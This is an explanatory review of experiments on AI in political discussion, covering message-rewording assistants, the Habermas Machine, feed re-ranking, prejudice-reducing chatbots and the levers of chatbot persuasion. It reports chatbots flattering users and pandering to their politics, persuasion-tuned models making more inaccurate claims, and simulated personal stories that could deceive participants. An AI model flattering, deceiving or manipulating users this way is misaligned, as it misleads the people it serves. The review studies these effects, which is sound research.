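Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans for online chats about gun laws, pairing people who wanted stricter laws with people who did not. In randomly selected chats, one partner had help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. At every other turn, the program held back that person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that people can legitimately hold different views, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit the message or keep the original. Writers accepted a rewording about two-thirds of the time.

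The assistant mainly helped the person who received the reworded messages. When someone had at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on feeling understood and respected than people in unassisted chats did. These partners also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect political opponents and listen to them. The effect on democratic reciprocity was about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions, but only 44% of participants had chats that long, and that estimate is reliable only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed. People who used the assistant did not rate their conversations any higher, though they too became more willing to respect opponents.

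The assistant did not change anyone's views on gun laws. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that a model can improve a conversation without manipulating people into a particular position. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the effects had lasted. A messaging app could leave such an assistant on permanently, but people might feel less understood once they suspected that a model had written the kind words.

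*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a similar experiment with groups of three or four people, who could switch groups over four short rounds of discussion. It concludes that AI message suggestions can make people less likely to end up only among those who agree with them. Here too, people mixed more but few changed their stance (6.4% of participants at any point).

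### Drafting a statement that a divided group can endorse

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built at Google DeepMind that uses language models to do the work of a mediator who meets each person in a dispute privately, then proposes something that everyone might accept. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. A group, usually of five people, spends about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

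1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The program combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. Participants rank the statements the system returns, and each privately criticises the winner.
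5. The system uses the criticisms to write and select revised statements. Participants rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The model that predicts rankings in effect simulates a set of respondents. Its mistakes do limited harm because the participants then cast their own votes.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The comparison did not include revision by the human mediators after criticism. Revision helped the machine, as participants preferred its revised statements to its first ones in 64 to 68% of choices.

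Group members also moved closer together. The study measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without mediation. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

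The 8-point rise means that ideological polarisation fell within small groups, but it is not evidence that people felt warmer towards opponents. Tessler and colleagues surveyed participants straight after the discussions, so their results do not show how long the agreement lasted.

A system that seeks wide approval might also neglect minority positions. Tessler and colleagues checked this by converting each text into numbers that placed it between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, after they could object. This is good evidence that the drafts did not simply repeat the majority view. But a vague statement can fall in the middle without including the minority's reasons. Participants' own views also moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

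*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for a voting rule that protects minorities, so that a coalition of, say, 30% of participants is certain to influence the outcome and can avoid the statements it dislikes most. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) instead defines "common ground" less strictly, as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe it. Under this definition, a useful statement could set out exactly where the group disagrees and leave the decision to a vote.

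The designer's choices matter more when many groups use the same system. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to reflect the British population discussed nine issues in small groups. Opinion across the groups shifted in a consistent direction on five of the issues. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction its members' opinions moved. This is evidence against the model having steered them, though it doesn't rule out a small influence.

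*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects broader objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and notes that Habermas did not want discussion to be structured around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of optimisation target, training data and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The Habermas Machine also cannot check facts, so a misinformed group may receive a well-written statement that repeats its errors.

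### Moving hostile posts down a feed

Many people encounter their political opponents mainly through social media posts. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, neither chronological feeds nor fewer posts from like-minded sources had a detectable effect on polarisation. Neither change depended on whether a post was hostile. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to re-rank posts by their content. They tested this on the feeds of real X users rather than on a simulated network.

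Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server before they saw it. A classifier first picked out the political posts. A language model then checked each of these for eight things:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
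- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep socially distant from opponents
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

A post's score was the number of these it expressed, and a post that scored four or more counted as hostile. For example, a post would score four if it called the other party evil, rejected any compromise with it, urged officials to ignore an election result and told readers to drop friends who voted for the other party. A post that only insulted the other party would score one and would not be moved.

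The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes to the feeds in the first three days. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a trial that pushed hostile posts down the feed and 529 were in a trial that added more of them. Each trial had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
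| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which nearly reach zero, so the true effects on warmth could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.1 degrees to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation, which is fair arithmetic because that rise averaged about 0.7 degrees a year. But the rise has lasted for decades, and the researchers measured their effect only once after the trial, the next day, when the changes in anger had already faded. A platform that adopted the ranking would apply it continuously, which might sustain the effect or let people get used to it.

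Demand effects are a smaller worry here than in most of these studies, because 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. But a method that most users don't notice is also risky. The researchers used the same scoring system to warm people's feelings and to cool them, and a platform owner could do the same with a different list of factors.

Even the original list involves political judgement. People can refuse to work with the other party on principle, and judging whether a reading of a disputed fact is biased requires a view of the fact. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans, which is some reassurance about this version of the list. Leaving feeds alone would not be neutral either. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts in the study, so a feed that ranks by engagement probably already promotes some hostile ones. *Embedding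 Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), the laboratory study that the scoring method came from, also tested warning labels and removal. Moving a post down restricts speech less than removing it, since users can still find it by scrolling.

### Talking with a chatbot instead of an opponent

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a supporter of one party. The researchers separately varied the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. They expected people to soften most when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed. The table shows changes relative to people whose chatbot shared both their party and their view.

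| Chatbot's role | Change in affective polarisation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 degrees | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 degrees | Cooler towards their own party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 degrees | Warmer towards the other party |

The last result disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The result for a disagreeing member of participants' own party shows a weakness in the measure, because affective polarisation also falls when people like their own side less, even if they think no better of their opponents.

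Participants' positions on the issue did not measurably change, and at least a month later the groups no longer differed measurably in their feelings towards the parties. The only effect still detectable was that people who had talked to a chatbot playing a disagreeing member of their own party saw a wider gap between their view and their party's. Participants also found the more effective conversations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have them. A chatbot can play a Republican who agrees with a Democrat about tariffs even if few Republicans do, in which case the conversation improves feelings by giving a false impression.

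Some chatbots argue directly against prejudice. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) tested conversations about transgender rights in an experiment with 2,877 US adults in November 2024. Participants first answered a questionnaire about their moral values, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. OpenAI's GPT-4o then had about six exchanges with each person in the treatment group and tried to fit its arguments to that person's values. The control group had no conversation.

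Warmth towards transgender people rose by 4 to 5 degrees, depending on the statistical method. Support for their rights rose by about 0.1 standard deviations, and willingness to act on that support, such as by signing a petition, rose by about 0.25. But 12.2% of the treatment group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group, which may have inflated these average increases. Under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts, only the effect on willingness to act remained above zero.

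One week later, 1,155 people answered again. The adjusted effect on warmth was then under 2 degrees and no longer distinguishable from zero. With so few people left, the confidence interval ran from about −1 to +5 degrees, so the effect may have vanished or held up fairly well. Face-to-face conversations of the kind the chatbot imitated have reduced prejudice for at least three months. The effects of the debunking conversations covered earlier also lasted longer, perhaps because a fact that undermines a theory is easier to remember than a friendly mood.

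It is also unclear how much the tailoring contributed. GPT-4o put fairness first in about nine chats out of ten, whatever the participant's own priorities. People whose values it happened to match warmed more, but the researchers did not assign the degree of matching at random. The instructions also included simulated personal stories. If a participant believed one was real, that would be manipulation by deception, even in a good cause. The researchers measured support for new anti-discrimination laws, so the chatbot was campaigning on policy as well as reducing prejudice. Opponents of those laws could reasonably object to a public body or a platform running such a chatbot.

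The effect was small in a stricter comparison. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 US adults talk with a model about either undocumented immigrants or smartphones. Immediately afterwards, prejudice against undocumented immigrants was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the group that had discussed them.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

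Outside experiments, chatbots usually have no instructions to challenge their users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement. The resulting tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already think, called sycophancy, could push people with opposing views further apart.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Some participants talked with a chatbot told to validate their views, and others with one told to question them. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with a control group, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4 points, while the questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points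 less extreme.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of praise and information separately. A flattering chatbot made views more extreme than a disagreeable one did, but only when both supplied facts. The one-sided selection of facts changed opinions, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Much of flattery's effect on opinions therefore seems to come from selected facts, which can also make arguments for a conspiracy theory persuasive. Participants did not notice the selection and considered the flattering chatbot unbiased, but they considered the disagreeable one highly biased.

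These effects came from chatbots instructed to flatter. GPT-4o without such instructions did not significantly increase extremity. But ordinary chatbots also adapt to their users' politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok using simulated users who revealed their leanings indirectly. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This could push users apart, rather than all in one direction as a fixed political slant would. The audit measured only what the chatbots wrote, not its effect on people.

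Two other studies found harm from flattery outside politics. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. An unmodified GPT chatbot raised their confidence by 5.4 points, about as much as one told to supply examples that fitted their guess. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss real personal conflicts with a chatbot. Compared with a chatbot designed not to flatter, a flattering one left them surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. This is closer to political hostility than a more extreme opinion on healthcare is. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have done better with no chatbot.

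*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who had no chatbot, and its result suggests the opposite. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing money, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. They said which way they were leaning, and then a random selection of them consulted an AI. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

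Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the information that comes with it. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering than usual, the narrowing largely disappeared, but people ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that an ordinary model did not make political views significantly more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann's study is weaker evidence about partisan hostility, because few of the 30 decisions involved party loyalty and the conversations were one-offs. Someone who discusses politics with the same chatbot for months may stop discounting its agreement.

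Whether chatbots become more flattering depends partly on what users want. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an extra-flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time across 102 other models. The two studies are consistent if most people like the amount of agreement they already get. In that case, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots more flattering or to offer ones that challenge people's views.

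## What makes a chatbot politically persuasive?

A chatbot's persuasive power could come from the size of the model, the way its developer trained it, the style of argument it uses or the information it has about the user. If size matters most, the few companies that can afford the largest models will have the most persuasive ones, but if a cheap form of training matters most, a small group could make a freely available model highly persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, compared these possibilities directly. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

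### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three survey experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant was assigned one of 707 political positions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the position, and rated the statements again afterwards. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

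After a persuasive conversation, participants' agreement was on average 9.4 points higher than that of a control group that had none. The researchers also randomised which model each person talked to, what extra training it had, which style of argument it used and whether it received information about the participant, so they could estimate the effect of each.

The study reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part in more than one experiment, so there were only 42,357 distinct individuals. They were paid survey-takers and not a representative sample, but weighting the results to match the British population by age, sex and education made little difference.

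| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
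| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The first two rows compare a conversation with a 200-word message by the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although the GPT-4o figures in the table give 48%. A conversation lets the model answer objections, but it also takes much longer than reading 200 words and leaves room for more arguments. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these differences contributes.

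### Model size and the developer's training

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation, or compute, that went into its first training on text. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.59 points for every tenfold increase:

points added = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

Doubling the compute would add about half a point, and multiplying it by 100 would add 3.2 points. The best evidence for this relationship comes from open models, which the researchers could train themselves. They gave them all the same training in ordinary conversation, so that the models differed mainly in size, and found a gain of 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute.

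Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference (an estimated 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). Each company post-trains its models in its own way, and this can matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which probably took about 5 times as much compute to train, moved it by 10.5 points, and Grok 3, which probably took about 12 times as much, moved it by 9.1.

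The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. That gain is larger than the formula predicts from 100 times as much compute. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the later training for outsiders to tell which part was responsible. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive without announcing it, and perhaps without meaning to.

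### Choosing replies with a reward model

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The other was to leave the chatbot unchanged and add a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model scored them given the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

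This method can help only if the drafts differ in persuasiveness and the reward model can predict which are better. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical draft. A perfect reward model would achieve that full gain, while one whose predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with actual persuasiveness would gain about 0.5 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts were more alike.

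The gain was large for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In a July 2025 preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.83 points, getting the same gain from size alone would take about 40 times as much compute.

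Someone with little computing power might therefore build a persuasive chatbot outside the control of any large developer. But the researchers trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, with people's opinions measured before and after each one, and such data is slow and expensive to collect. The reward model was also a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so this system still depended on OpenAI.

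Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments worked better in a newer experiment. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some of the texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three stages of training. The first stage used conspiracy web pages, the second added persuasive arguments, and the third added pairs of stronger and weaker arguments from which the model could learn a preference. Texts from the second stage changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the first. The third stage made no further detectable difference.

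The two studies probably reached different results on imitation because they started from different models. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation and had instructions to persuade. A model that has just been trained on conspiracy websites has more to learn from examples of good argument. The third stage may have failed because its pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the second. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they measured opinions only immediately after reading.

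### Does it help to know the user?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made a chatbot more persuasive by an average of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tested three methods, none of which added more than one point. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons. The other two used these and nine further details, including age, party and trust in AI, to fine-tune the chatbot or to train the reward model. Many people worry that a chatbot could use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. This worry grew after reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used personal data to target voters in 2016.

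Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger effect in a study of 900 people who interacted with GPT-4 or a human persuader. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without it, and a success rate of 64.4%. These figures appear to express the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%. Dalmiere and colleagues convert the increase in odds to an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The 0.43-point effect in the British study would be about 0.02 standard deviations if people's answers had a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points.

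Most of the apparent conflict arises because the teams made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues got their 81.2% figure by comparing GPT-4 with personal information to people without it, so the figure combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had over people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without the information, which isolates the effect of personalisation. Their sample was also far larger, so chance is less likely to have distorted their result.

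The British figure reflects only the effect of giving the model extra information about the user. Adapting to the user may still help, because even a model with no personal data can respond to what someone writes during the conversation. The extra information might be more valuable for a single message, where the model has no replies to learn from. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies with 1,788 participants in which personalised ChatGPT messages had more influence than generic ones, on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving.

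The evidence for personalised messages is weaker in politics. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither messages tailored to the individual nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A small study could easily miss an effect of 0.43 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for people's starting views, a study would need about 19,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 3 points, roughly the advantage of conversation in the British study, would take only about 400 per group. Sample size is therefore a better explanation for the conflicting results on personalisation than for those on conversation.

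Dalmiere and colleagues also found that personalised GPT-4 texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts. All their persuasive texts were personalised, so this result applies to GPT-4's texts as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the personal details. The result is also uncertain, because a follow-up analysis in the same paper found that GPT-4's texts changed opinions more than neutral texts at low, medium and high starting opinions, which is hard to reconcile with equal averages.

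### Facts compared with other strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions. The most basic told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Four others told it to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, show that similar people agreed, or appeal to the participant's moral values. One used deep canvassing, in which a persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens. Another used techniques from debates in the British Parliament, and the last let the model choose freely among all the strategies.

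The instruction to supply facts worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Later work suggests that it makes some models more persuasive and others less. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.37 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. They might work better when a person uses them, because people may not believe that a machine is listening sympathetically or has experiences to share.

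In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the political scientist Ethan Porter says the findings on chatbot persuasion make clear that people do not simply reject facts that conflict with their prior beliefs. Some political psychologists would not have expected facts to be the most persuasive approach. According to theories of motivated reasoning, people reject evidence that threatens their political identity, so a persuader should appeal to that identity instead.

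### Is the number of claims what persuades?

The researchers' proposed explanation is information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change.

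This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between instructions. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so they can conclude that telling a model to supply facts made it more persuasive, but they did not assign the number of claims. The same instruction may also have made replies longer, more confident or more focused on the issue, and any of these, rather than the number of claims, could have changed people's minds. The correlation is also based on only eight strategies, and its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. A direct test would vary the number of claims at random while holding the length and tone of the replies constant.

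The study's other results give the explanation mixed support. Adding a reward model to the open models increased persuasion by 2.32 points and produced 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. The explanation fits the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions much better. Conversations with that combination contained 22.5 claims, compared with an average of 5.6, and moved opinion by 6.5 points more than average. The extra claims would account for about 5.1 of those points. Across all the conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, or 75% among commercial models.

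### Candidates in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies, in a study that *Nature* published at the same time. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 people in the United States rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The team instructed the chatbots to be respectful and use facts, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

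In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot's effect on likely Harris voters was 2.3 points according to Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, but 1.51 points according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Both sources describe the effects as about four times those of traditional political advertising in earlier US elections.

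In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in the last week or two before their elections, chatbots moved voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate about 10 points toward that candidate. The effect was smaller in the United States, even though the experiment there took place two months before the election, when one might expect opinions to be less firm. A likely reason is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, so a chatbot had little to add.

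Two other results fit this explanation. The largest effect came from a test with about 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters would have had settled views. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade, according to Scientific American. But the countries differ in many ways besides what voters know, so the explanation is only plausible.

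Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle explains in the article that the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own. Waldron reports, however, that in Canada and Poland voting intentions also moved by about 10 points.

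Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts more directly than the British team, by preventing a model from using them. The persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, which would leave about 2 of the 10 points there. A model that cannot cite facts probably also gives vaguer and less relevant answers, which may explain part of the fall. The result suggests that evidence matters, but it does not show that each additional claim makes a chatbot more persuasive.

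The team also classified 27 persuasion strategies in the conversations. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. The models chose these strategies themselves, so they may have used some of them mainly with people who were already resisting.

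### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. In a check on 198 messages, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Accuracy fell when researchers told the most persuasive models to supply facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions. The model made more than 25 claims per conversation with the instruction and fewer than 10 without it. Accurate claims therefore rose from at most 8 per conversation to roughly 16, and inaccurate claims from at most 2 to roughly 10.

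David Rand, who co-authored both studies, compares this to filling a quota. He told Science News that a model that has to provide a very large number of facts will "eventually" run out of good ones and have to add some that are not so good. On this account, the false claims result from the demand for information and are not the reason people change their minds.

Some evidence supports him. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use invented information, it became no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, more inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. But the instruction to invent information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

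A more persuasive model is not always less accurate. Among the open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness unchanged. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, telling GPT-4o to be accurate made its arguments against a theory only slightly less persuasive. The trade-off is probably worst when a model is told to make many claims for a position with little good evidence. The newest models in the British study date from spring 2025, and more knowledgeable ones may be able to supply more facts before they run out.

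To estimate what someone could achieve by combining every method, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. They predicted each conversation's effect without using its result, to avoid simply selecting conversations that happened to go well. The 500 conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

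In each of the three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for the other candidate. The team checked the claims with an AI fact-checker that they had compared with professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. Political bias in the AI fact-checker is therefore an unlikely explanation.

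Rand attributes the difference to the models' training data. He says in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that if the internet contains many more inaccurate claims from the right, models will absorb that imbalance. The candidates could also contribute, because a chatbot arguing for a politician is likely to repeat that politician's claims. Three elections are too few to separate these explanations or to conclude that arguments for right-wing positions are always less accurate. In the United States, the less accurate chatbot was also less persuasive, which is further reason to doubt that falsehoods helped.

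### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later. Among those who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. At those rates, a 9-point shift in opinion would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on Americans' views of the candidates remained after a month, or a little over one point for Trump voters who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot.

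By contrast, belief in conspiracy theories had not noticeably risen again two months after a debunking conversation. One possible reason is that people who change their minds about a tax or a presidential candidate soon hear the other side again from the news, friends and campaigns, while someone who begins to doubt a theory about the moon landing may not hear another argument for it for months.

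The British follow-up covered only GPT-4o without special training in persuasion. Nobody has measured how much of the most persuasive combination's 15.9-point effect remains after a month. If people forget most of the chatbot's 22 claims, the effect added by that combination may fade faster than the rest.

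## Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

The British experiments compared persuasion by chatbots with no persuasion. Researchers have to give chatbots and people the same task to find out whether chatbots persuade better.

Early tests mostly used short written messages. For *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 participants and found that text from early OpenAI models could change views on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Other teams compared model-written text with human-written propaganda and vaccination messages, and later compared models with paid laypeople in live conversation.

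*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven of these studies, with 17,422 participants, and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). But the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Four studies tested single messages from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and three tested conversations, two of them with newer Claude models. Seven studies are too few to tell whether the model, the format or the subject caused the variation.

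### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents than the average survey-taker. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. The platform then matched them at random with a human or an AI persuader for a typed conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told which they had. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to supply facts, the instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in 2025.

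| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Human effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None; £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 contestants over four rounds; £24 an hour | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research; £30 an hour | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; typically 10,000 career conversations; £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |

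The AI's own effect was about 13 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten positions everyone argued for. The top performer in each expert group and in the tournament group won £1,000.

Expertise made little difference. Elite debaters did about one point better than the tournament winners, and the canvassers did slightly worse. Neither group was doing quite what it had trained for, because debaters learn to win over judges who hear both sides and canvassers normally speak rather than type.

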